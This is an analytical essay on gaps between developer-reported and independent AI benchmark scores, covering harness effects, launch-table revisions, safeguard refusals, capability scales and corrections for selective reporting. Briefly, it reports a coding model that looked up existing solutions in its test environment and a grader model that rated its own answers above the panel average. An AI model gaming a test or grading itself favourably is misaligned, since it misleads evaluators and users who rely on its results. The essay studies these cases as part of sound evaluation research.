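*Favourable selection* means the developer picked a result or a setup because it scored well. The *shortfall* is the part of the score that the independent tester lost through faults or restricted access. A setup difference can be innocent, or it can be favourable selection if the developer tried several setups and kept the best. The scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, but experiments that change one setting at a time show how large a gap setup can produce.

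### Harnesses, versions and hosting companies

Changing only the harness can move a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, and Epoch AI concludes that the harness matters as much as the model's ability. An honest developer with a better harness could therefore report a score that exceeds the independent one by well over SPAR's average gap.

OpenAI reported a score of 76.3% for GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, while Epoch AI measured 68%, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). gu-log attributes the whole difference to the harness. That is plausible, but an outsider would have to run OpenAI's exact setup to confirm it. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

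Independent testers improve their harnesses too. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. Estimates of developers' house effects based on the older scores would therefore have been too high.

Updates to the benchmark can have the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents' work on a command line. Correcting the defects raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. A developer's score on the corrected version would look inflated beside an independent score on the old one.

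For open models, the hosting company can affect scores more than anything else. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through a range of providers and kept everything else constant. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, scores ranged from around 80% with the best providers to below 40% with the worst. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers here, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so the range overstates the provider's usual effect. The programming interface can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on the agentic test tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

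Nearly all of these access faults lower the independent score, so averaging over more testers would not cancel them. Evaluators often look for such faults by checking whether they can reproduce a developer's published result. The Center for AI Safety did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 figures before testing other models (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it weakens the comparison between the two scores, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup until they match will find a gap near zero even if the developer's score was too high.

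Developers' tests also have faults. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from 66.8% to 71.4%. A more serious fault affected IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The Decoder reports that its test environment contained the projects' later history and that the model had looked up the existing solutions.

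Correcting old scores for setup requires a record of the settings, which is rarely available. In the 180 combinations with both developer and independent scores, Reuel and colleagues found the temperature and output limit for none of the developers' results and, on average, 16.6% of the independent ones. Some developers may have disclosed these settings in documents the database did not capture.

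### The GPT-6 Astra launch

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how the choice of setup can distort a comparison even when every number is accurate. OpenAI's table listed Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, as TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still far above Sol. The same table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but TNW reports that the model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

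OpenAI may not have measured the 99.9% itself. A draft that it sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, and both figures match ARC Prize's own results for the harness with OpenAI's features. OpenAI seems to have chosen the best of the twelve results that ARC Prize measured. Even when an independent tester prevents measurement errors, a developer can still quote only the best result.

Other figures in the launch post changed after OpenAI first published it. Forlini compared archived copies from 3 September with the post a day later, and OpenAI's table of 5 September completes the sequence:

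| Result | 3 Sept, first version | 3 Sept, about 5:20 pm | 4 Sept | 5 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

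All five results returned to their original values. The temporary mathematics scores made Astra look better against its rivals, while the temporary exploit score made Astra's lead over Sol look smaller. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark rose by almost 2 points and stayed there. The revisions therefore give little evidence of a lasting bias in OpenAI's favour, but anyone who copied the post into a database on the first evening would have recorded different gaps between models from someone who copied it two days later.

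Some of the swings also look larger than they are. The FrontierMath scores are consistent with a test of 41 problems, so Fable 5.1's fall of almost 10 points would amount to four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that late changes before a launch are common. Anka Reuel, the first author of *Evaluation Cards*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy were more suspicious, and noted that re-running tests under different conditions can be quick and good for marketing. They also criticised OpenAI for not stating how many items its hallucination test contains.

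### Refusals and rerouting with Claude Fable 5

Safeguards can lower an independent score far more than a weak harness does. Anthropic screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Through the API, Fable 5 refused them, and the tester could either count the refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8.

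*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how much Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond depends on how refused questions are scored. Vals AI, an independent testing company, gave the model 93.18% and second place when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, the model scored 55.56% and came 94th. The difference is about 75 of the 198 questions. OpenAI's launch table lists Fable 5 at 92.6%, which is 0.6 points below Vals AI's first score and 37 points above its second.

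A 37-point gap like this one adds about 0.2 points to the mean of 194 pairs, and five of them would add about one point. SPAR sets aside gaps more than three standard deviations from a benchmark's average, which should catch the most extreme cases if the other gaps on that benchmark are similar.

Broad averages can hide the effect of refusals and rerouting. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in Fable 5's Intelligence Index run, and it published a score combining both models' answers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Because the two sets contain different tasks, the gap between these rates is not an exact measure of rerouting's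 effect.

Some independent scores never appeared. ARC Prize declined to run its private tests on Fable 5 at the time because Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days. Its *Results* page now lists Fable 5 on the first two ARC-AGI tests but not on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic could also adjust its safeguards at any time, so two careful testers could get different scores if they ran the same test a month apart.

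### Best attainable or typical performance

Some gaps would remain even if nobody made mistakes or picked favourable results, because testers want to know different things. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. ARC Prize now runs both kinds of test for the same reason.

Which score needs correcting depends on what we want to measure. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is 37 points too high for comparing it with other models on equal terms. But if we want the best performance anyone has got from Astra, the 99.9% needs no correction and the standard-harness score is 37 points too low. A house effect estimated for one purpose can therefore be badly wrong for the other.

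Developers are better placed to measure a model's best attainable performance, because they know their models well and can test them without safeguards. An independent score is closer to a lower limit on that performance, and the most useful check is for an outsider to repeat the developer's setup. Even an independent score can be too high for a customer who uses a lower effort setting. On Artificial Analysis' index, Astra scores 57 at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low. For Fable 5, the performance a typical customer gets also includes the refusals and the answers from Opus 4.8.

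*The Economist*'s model includes a term for a milder version of this problem, the difference between polls of all adults and polls of likely voters. Estimating a similar term for harnesses would require scores for many models under several labelled setups. The results for Astra suggest that a fixed adjustment would not be enough, because switching from the standard harness to the one with OpenAI's features added 36 points at maximum effort, 60 at medium and 80 at low.

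## Adding a developer term to a common capability scale

AI developers mostly test their own models, but they use many of the same benchmarks, so a statistical model can place all the AI models on one scale. It can then use each AI model's position on that scale to predict its score on each benchmark. If a developer's published scores are consistently higher than predicted, the developer may have a house effect, or its models may be particularly good at those benchmarks.

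### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each AI model one number for capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. The researchers estimate this *latent capability* from the scores because they can't observe it directly.

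The method can compare models that have no test in common. In a made-up example where all slopes are 1, model P scores 73% on test 1 and model Q scores 73% on test 2. On this curve, a score of 73% means that a model's capability is 1 unit above the test's difficulty. A third model took both tests and scored 50% on test 1 and 27% on test 2, so test 2 is 1 unit harder. Q is therefore 1 unit more capable than P.

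Real scores never agree this exactly, so Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with three or fewer scores.

The formula alone does not give a unique set of values. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1, which only fixes the zero and the unit of the scale. Using a different benchmark changed the results little.

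On this scale, the capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year, so modest inflation would matter if it affected all of a model's scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) has a capability of 1.97 and scored 55% on GPQA Diamond when Epoch AI tested it, while GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and scored 84.5%. On a curve through those two points, 5 extra percentage points at GPT-5's level look like about 0.2 units of capability, or around four months of progress.

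### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year.

Before fitting the scale, Epoch AI adjusts some benchmarks so that random guessing counts as 0 and the best achievable score counts as 1. Adjusting for the best achievable score matters for tests with faulty questions, such as the first version of FrontierMath, where 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers had errors. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get an index value.

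All of the index's 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores date from 2022 or earlier, except Cybench, a cybersecurity test from 2024. Epoch AI accepts that developers may publish only their best results. To reduce this bias, it relies on its own tests and on independent leaderboards, because it and the leaderboards publish scores whether they are good or bad. This probably works well for recent models, which have many independent scores, but it helps less with older ones. It also doesn't measure the bias.

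In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale, largely from Epoch AI's data, to study how fast the price of a given level of AI quality falls. Developers had reported 26% of the 4,605 scores, and another 17% had no recorded source. Developers had reported 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones.

Errors in those ten benchmarks could distort the distances between models without changing their order. Zhu found that six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Leaving out the six barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it lowered one of Zhu's estimates of the yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices from 59% to 32%. Developers had reported most of the scores on five of the six, so changes in how they ran or chose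 their tests might also have contributed to these differences between years.

### Variants of the scale

Epoch AI has replaced the least-squares fit in its index with a combination of item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams, and Bayesian modelling, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. OpenAI's o3, for example, has an index value of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. An interval like this accounts for scatter in the scores, but not for the possibility that all of one company's reported scores are slightly too high.

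Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, came closer to adding a developer term. They analysed more than 4,000 open models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, the "contributor" who had submitted the model for about 9%, and the model's architecture for 4%.

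The contributor share differs from a house effect because Hugging Face ran the tests itself, so contributors could not report flattering scores of their own. Hardy and colleagues describe the contributor as a label for the model's origins, which covers differences in training data, computing power, tuning and documentation. Most of the 9% could therefore reflect some contributors making better models. A further 4% came from contributors whose models did unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks.

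Their results also show that an adjustment can strongly affect the top of a ranking. When they ranked models by general ability after allowing for contributors and other factors, only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. About 90% stayed in the top tenth.

### An illustrative extension

None of these models has a term for who reported a score. Adding one is easy on paper. The version below is only an illustration. It uses the logit scale, on which the S-curve becomes a straight line:

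logit(score) = a(C − D) + S + rH + U + noise

The first part is the original formula, with *a* for the slope, *C* for capability and *D* for difficulty. The other terms are:

- *S* is *specialisation*, a real difference in strength across subjects. It has one value for each developer and subject, such as coding or vision, and averages zero across a developer's subjects.
- *H* is the developer's house effect. The switch *r* is 1 for scores that the developer reported and 0 for independent ones, so *H* affects only the former.
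- *U* is the setup effect of the harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts, measured against a standard setup.

On this scale, the same house effect adds fewer points to a high score than to one near 50%. If *H* is 0.2, it raises a score of 50% by 5 points, a score of 85% by 2.4 points and a score of 96% by 0.7 points. This seems reasonable, because a developer has little room to exaggerate near the top.

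### Why a developer's own scores are not enough

Suppose that only the developer has tested its models, that every slope is 1, and that *S* and *U* are zero. Each predicted score then depends only on *C* + *H* − *D*. Scores for other companies' models help to determine the difficulty *D*, but they don't help to divide *C* + *H* into capability and house effect. If we raise the capability of all the developer's models by 0.2 and lower its house effect by 0.2, every prediction stays the same, so the data can't distinguish excellent models with accurate scores from weaker models with inflated ones.

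Capability has a larger effect on benchmarks with steeper slopes, while *H* adds the same amount to every benchmark. Unequal slopes can therefore separate the two in theory, but they hardly help in practice. With slopes of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the same swap changes the predicted logits by −0.04, 0 and +0.04, or at most 1 percentage point. The standard error on a 198-question test is about 3.5 points for a model that scores 50%.

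Even a pattern this small might be detectable with many scores, but the estimate would then depend on the S-curve having exactly the right shape. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits their data about as well as the S-curve.

Statistical software would still return an estimate for *H*, but the estimate would come mostly from the prior. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 for capabilities and 0.2 for house effects. If a developer reports one score that is much higher than expected, and we ignore noise, the fit attributes 96% of the difference to capability and 4% to the house effect.

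More models from the same developer can make the estimate worse. With 20 models and a prior that treats their capabilities as unrelated, the fit would attribute 44% of their average advantage to the house effect, even if the developer is just good at building models. The contributor share that Hardy and colleagues found suggests this could realistically happen.

A related problem arises with Anthropic's system cards. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the company has included its own version of the Epoch index since Claude Mythos Preview, adding results from internal benchmarks. Outsiders generally cannot run a company's internal benchmarks, so they cannot check whether those results are too high. Comparisons between Anthropic's own models could still be sound, because a house effect that is the same for all of them would cancel out.

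### How outside scores break the tie

Independent scores for the same models on other benchmarks help determine *C*. Suppose independent tests give a model a capability estimate of 1.0, while the developer's scores on different tests give 1.2. The difference of 0.2 may be the developer's house effect, but it may also arise because the model is unusually good at the subjects the developer tested.

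If all the scores on a benchmark come from developers, a bias they all shared would only make the benchmark look easier. The fit could show that one developer's scores are higher than another's, but not that both are too high.

Matched pairs avoid these problems. Capability, difficulty and specialisation are the same for both scores in a pair, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other:

developer's logit − independent logit = H + setup difference + noise

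Suppose the developer reports 77% and an independent tester gets 73% with the same setup. The logits are about 1.2 and 1.0, so the estimated house effect is about 0.2. If the developer reports 85% for another model that nobody else has tested, the corrected score is about 82%.

This table lists what the fit can estimate from each kind of data, apart from noise:

| Available scores | What the fit can estimate |
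|---|---|
| Only the developer's | Capability and house effect combined |
| Independent scores on other benchmarks | House effect and specialisation combined |
| Matched pairs with different setups | House effect and setup difference combined |
| Matched pairs with the same setup | House effect |

Even the last row treats the independent tester as an *anchor*, a source assumed to be unbiased. If access faults lower the independent score, the estimated house effect will be too large. The setup problem in the third row is also common. If a developer always uses its own harness and outsiders never do, more such pairs won't separate the house effect from the harness effect. Someone would have to test the same model with both harnesses.

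The data behind the Epoch index would need some rearranging before anyone could estimate *H* from it. Epoch AI assigns each benchmark to a single class of source, so the index probably includes few matched pairs. It also keeps only a model's highest score on each benchmark, which would discard one score from any pair. Zhu kept repeated scores, and 357 combinations of model and benchmark had more than one. About three quarters of the extra scores were on benchmarks where developers were the main source. Some of these may come from companies testing one another's models.

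Scores that developers report for rivals' models could be useful, because several developers would then have tested the same models. Researchers already use this kind of overlap to study AI models that grade other models' answers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) had several models grade one another and compared each grader's marks with the panel's average. On one of the two benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave every other model lower marks than the average, but marked its own answers 0.41 points above it.

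The same comparison suggests that one house effect per developer may be too simple. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on one benchmark and among the harshest on the other. If developers' reporting varies as much between subjects, a correction estimated from coding tests could be wrong for science tests. The scores a developer reports for rivals' models help only if it ran the tests itself instead of copying the results from another report.

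### A worked correction

Suppose a developer has four matched pairs, all with similar setups, and its scores are 6 points higher on average. Four pairs are too few to take that average at face value, so we can shrink it towards a positive prior, as forecasters do with polls that a campaign paid for. With a prior mean of +2 points and a weight of *n*/(*n* + 5), the estimate is:

house effect = 2 + 4/(4 + 5) × (6 − 2) ≈ 3.8 points

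The prior has a weight of 5/9 here, more than the data, so each extra point in the prior mean raises the estimate by more than half a point. It is unclear what the prior mean should be, because the measured averages differ. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond gave about +1, and SPAR's broader comparison gave +5.

The constant of 5 is also a guess. By the same rule as for pollsters, it is right if a developer's gaps vary from test to test with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and true house effects vary between developers with one of about 2.7. If gaps varied by only 4 points, not much more than chance produces on a short test, the constant would be about 2. If they varied by 11 points, as SPAR's results suggest for all developers together, it would be about 17. The estimated house effect depends on both choices:

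| Prior mean | Constant of 2 | Constant of 5 | Constant of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| +2 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| +5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

More pairs would bring the estimates closer together. With 20 pairs, the same average gap and a constant of 5, the three priors give 4.8, 5.2 and 5.8 points.

The estimate of 3.8 is also uncertain. With standard deviations of 6 and 2.7 points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 7.7, so the developer may have no house effect. The uncertainty is larger for a single new score. If the developer reports 80% on a test nobody else has run, the best guess at an independent result is about 76%, with a 95% range of roughly 64% to 89%. The correction is more useful for an average over many tests, because the differences between tests partly cancel. Over 20 tests, the range narrows to about 5 points either way.

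Subtracting a fixed number of points can overcorrect scores near the top of the scale. If the developer reports 95%, subtracting 3.8 points raises the error rate from 5% to 8.8%. Converting the correction to logits first works better. If the four pairs had scores of around 75%, then 3.8 points correspond to about 0.2 logits, which lowers a reported 95% only to 94%.

### Real strengths that look like reporting bias

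Using residuals, the differences between a developer's published scores and those the common scale predicts, can penalise a developer for what its models are good at. The method is attractive because there are so few matched pairs.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham reports a pattern of this kind in the data behind the Epoch index. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation in scores. The first combination accounted for about half the variation. It gave fairly similar positive weights to the main benchmarks, so Burnham interpreted it as general capability.

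The second combination gave positive weights to tests of working through tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of visual understanding and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham called this combination "Claudiness" and thought it matched Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

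Anthropic's reporting can hardly explain the pattern, because Burnham used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later, which excludes all the developer-reported benchmarks now in the index except Cybench. The evidence that the pattern exists is weaker. The second combination was only borderline significant when he compared it with random data. He also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which might make models from one company look more alike than they are.

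Other results are consistent with this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photo was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI ran the SWE-bench tests itself, so Anthropic's reporting did not cause the unexpectedly high scores.

Zhu tested whether benchmarks behave differently for models from different groups of developers, after allowing for general capability, and found that three of the ten linking benchmarks did. Epoch AI had run every test for two of these, GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test called OTIS Mock AIME. The result was marginal for GPQA Diamond (p = 0.048) and much clearer for OTIS Mock AIME (p = 0.002). The third was HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Zhu had no HellaSwag scores from Epoch AI's own runs, so that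 difference could partly reflect reporting.

Subtracting a developer's average residual can make accurate scores wrong. Suppose a developer's models truly score 6 points above prediction on coding tests and 6 points below it on vision tests, and the developer publishes accurate results for eight coding tests and two vision tests. Its average residual is (8 × 6 − 2 × 6)/10 = 3.6 points. If we treated that as a house effect and subtracted it, all ten scores would be 3.6 points too low. Matched pairs would have shown no gap. The developer's choice of tests may still misrepresent its models' overall ability, but lowering accurate scores does not fix that.

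A better approach is to estimate specialisation from independent scores first. Epoch AI already publishes separate index values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates the model's capability from the benchmarks in that subject. In Epoch AI's example, a model has a value of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. We should compare a developer's mathematics score for that model with the scale's prediction at 160, because the prediction at 155 would make a fairly reported score look inflated.

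This requires enough independent data in each subject. Epoch AI calculates a subject value only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two of the benchmarks. A model may not meet that condition when it has just come out, which is when its developer's scores most need checking.

Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular benchmark. An independent tester who runs the same benchmark will get the same high score, so the matched pair shows no gap and *H* stays near zero. In the illustrative model, the gain would count as specialisation or general capability, even if the AI model were no better at similar tasks outside the test. Epoch AI reports some evidence that this happens more with open-weight models than with proprietary ones. If so, the true capability gap between the two groups is wider than the index suggests.

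## Estimating what the unpublished results would show

Matched pairs can correct only the scores that a developer has published. If a company leaves a disappointing test out of its launch post, its models will look better than they are, even if outsiders rerun the tests it did report and find every number accurate. Correcting for this requires estimating scores that nobody outside the company has seen.

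### A table that is mostly empty

We can arrange public benchmark scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks from launch posts, system cards, technical reports and leaderboards, but these filled only 7.6% of the cells. After merging near-duplicates and dropping models and benchmarks with few scores, they had 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

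Their method, BenchPress, predicts the empty cells by starting from the model's average and the benchmark's average, then adding a correction based on two further numbers for each model and each benchmark. When the researchers hid half of a model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table, the median error was 4.6 points. For 27 newly released models, predicting the other scores from five known ones gave a median error of 4.8 points.

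These predictions are accurate enough to show roughly what a model would score on a test. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check them only against published scores, so they may not be accurate for results that developers chose to hide. Suppose a developer's scores scatter around 80%, and it withholds every score below that. If the published scores average 82.4% and the withheld ones 77.6%, a method that has learnt from the published scores will predict about 82.4% for both. Its predictions for the withheld scores will be almost 5 points too high, but a check against published scores will show no bias. BenchPress's 90% prediction intervals have the same weakness.

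The table also favours developers' own figures, because the researchers used the launch post's score rather than a leaderboard's when the two differed. It is unclear what share of the scores came from the model's own developer, since the paper gives about half in one passage and about four fifths in another.

### Three kinds of missing scores

How to fill a gap depends on why it exists. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

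- *Missing completely at random* means that the absence has nothing to do with any score, seen or unseen. A server fault that wipes out a few test runs is an example. The remaining scores are then a fair sample, and their average is noisier but not biased.
- *Missing at random* means that the absence depends on things we can observe, but not on the missing score once we have allowed for them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests that have become easy for the best models. If companies skip these tests for every model that is clearly strong, we can predict the missing scores from the models' other results.
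- *Missing not at random* means that the absence depends on the unseen score itself, even after we have allowed for everything observed. A developer might run a test, get a lower score than its model's other results would suggest, and leave it out.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists rate limits and safety refusals as causes of data missing completely at random. That may well be true of rate limits, but Claude Fable 5's refusals depended on the subject of the question. Dropping the refused questions from GPQA Diamond would raise the share of physics questions and lower the share of biology and chemistry questions. Adjusting for subject would fix this, unless the model also refused the harder questions within a subject.

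Published scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the unreported scores are missing at random, because the answer depends on their values. Any correction for selective reporting therefore needs an assumption from outside the published data, just as estimating house effects requires setting a zero point.

### The size of the bias

Suppose a developer's results scatter around expectation in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and it publishes only those above expectation. The average published result is then too high by:

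3 × √(2/π) ≈ 2.4 points

The published results also vary less than the full set, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points instead of 3, so the developer's record looks more consistent than it is.

The bias is smaller if the developer hides fewer results. If it publishes half of the results below expectation, the bias falls to 0.8 points. If it hides only those more than 3 points below expectation, about one in six of all results, the bias is 0.9 points.

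The bias grows in proportion to the scatter, which may be wider than 3 points. If BenchPress's errors followed a normal distribution, a median error of 4.6 points would imply a standard deviation of 6.8, and publishing only the better half of the results would raise their average by 5.4 points. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the error comes from the prediction method and from differences in setup.

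An independent tester would notice the selective reporting only if the scatter comes from luck. New runs of the published tests would then average 2.4 points lower, and matched pairs would show the gap. If the model is really better at the published tests than at the hidden ones, new runs would match the published scores.

### Heckman's two equations

In 1979, the economist James Heckman introduced a correction for data that are missing not at random. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied it to machine learning and, briefly, to benchmark tables. Applied to a developer's scores, the two equations are:

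the score appears if *g* + *u* > 0

score = *f* + *ε*

Here *f* is the score we would expect from what we can observe, such as the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The surprise, *ε*, is the actual score minus *f*, and its standard deviation is σ. In the first equation, *g* is the part of the decision to publish that we can predict, and *u* is the rest. The correlation between *u* and *ε* is ρ, which is positive if the developer is more likely to publish better-than-expected results.

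If *u* and *ε* follow a joint normal distribution and *u* has a standard deviation of 1, the average published score is:

*f* + ρσλ, where λ = φ(*g*)/Φ(*g*)

The quantity λ is the *inverse Mills ratio*. Its denominator, Φ(*g*), is the chance of publication, and φ(*g*) is the height of the normal curve at *g*. When publication is unlikely, λ is large, because a result has to be unusually good to appear. With σ at 3 points, the bias is:

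| Chance of publication | λ | Bias if ρ = 1 | Bias if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.195 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.798 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

The middle row with ρ = 1 is the developer that publishes only results above expectation.

Heckman's original method has two steps. The first uses both filled and empty cells to estimate the chance of publication, and so λ, for each score. The second fits the published scores with λ as an extra explanatory variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, so multiplying it by λ gives the bias to subtract. The first step requires a list of the results that the company could have published. Outsiders don't have this list, and if they count tests that the company never ran as withheld results, they will get the wrong chance of publication.

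### Why the correction needs an instrument

An *instrument* is something that affects whether a score appears but does not affect the score. Suppose, for example, that some launch posts have room for 90% of a company's results and others for only 50%, for reasons unrelated to the models. The models in both groups are equally good on average. If the published scores average 80.6% in the longer posts and 82.4% in the shorter ones, we can work out how strongly the companies select:

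ρσ = (82.4 − 80.6)/(0.798 − 0.195) ≈ 3.0

Subtracting 3.0 × λ from each average gives 80.0% for both groups. If the two averages had been equal before the subtraction, we would have concluded that the companies chose which results to publish without regard to how good they were.

Without an instrument, the chance of publication depends only on things that also affect the score. Suppose companies publish fewer results on hard tests, and the ones they do publish look surprisingly good. They may be hiding the bad results, or we may have overestimated how much difficulty lowers scores. Only the exact shape of λ, which follows from assuming normal distributions, can separate the two explanations, and it hardly helps because λ is close to a straight line over much of its range.

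### How well the correction works

Howe measured the importance of an instrument with simulated data, where the truth is known. Each run had 2,000 data points, of which the model saw the outcomes for about half. In the hardest case, the correlation between *u* and *ε* was 0.9. Howe then checked how often a 90% prediction interval contained the true value in the regions where data were least likely to appear:

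| Method | With an instrument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Heckman, two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | 89.1% | 84.7% |

With an instrument, both versions of the correction came close to the intended 90% coverage. Without one, the two-step version failed badly, and the joint version appeared to succeed only because its intervals became so wide that they usually contained the truth. Its average prediction was off by 0.58, more than the standard deviation of the noise (0.5), and it estimated the correlation at 0.14 instead of 0.9.

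These results are probably a best case for the method, because Howe generated the errors from the joint normal distribution that Heckman's equations assume, and real benchmark scores may not follow it.

Howe also tried a common alternative, importance weighting, which gives more weight to kinds of data that rarely appear. Even with the exact probabilities, its intervals contained the truth only 43.1% of the time, less often than with no correction. The few data points that appear in a neglected region tend to be the luckiest, and weighting increases their influence. If a developer publishes few vision results, giving them extra weight could therefore make the bias worse.

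Howe then fitted the equations, without an instrument, to real benchmark tables from Papers with Code, a site that collected results from research papers until it closed in 2025. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of +1 or −1, a standard sign that the data can't determine it. The other estimates differed even in sign. The correlation was +0.87 for one pair of image-recognition benchmarks, which would mean that researchers favoured good results, and −0.90 for machine translation, which would mean that they favoured bad ones. Howe presents these fits as a warning, not as estimates of selective reporting.

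### Candidate instruments

Howe suggests page limits and benchmark release dates as instruments for benchmark tables. Page limits might work for conference papers, but launch posts have no fixed limit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted 40 language benchmarks in the Qwen3.5 release and 43 benchmarks in the Kimi K2.5 release.

Release dates are more promising because a company can't publish a score on a test that doesn't exist yet. But a benchmark's age can also affect the score. Newer tests tend to be harder, though a common capability scale can allow for that. A bigger problem is that older tests have had more time to leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Companies have also had more chance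 to publish scores on older tests, so if leaks raise those scores, the correction will underestimate selective reporting.

Comparing only benchmarks that came out shortly before or after a launch would reduce this problem, since they would have had little time to leak. There may be enough of them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that 28.1% of the benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted in 2025 had come out that same year. However, some companies may get early access to new tests, and they may adopt them faster when their models do well on them.

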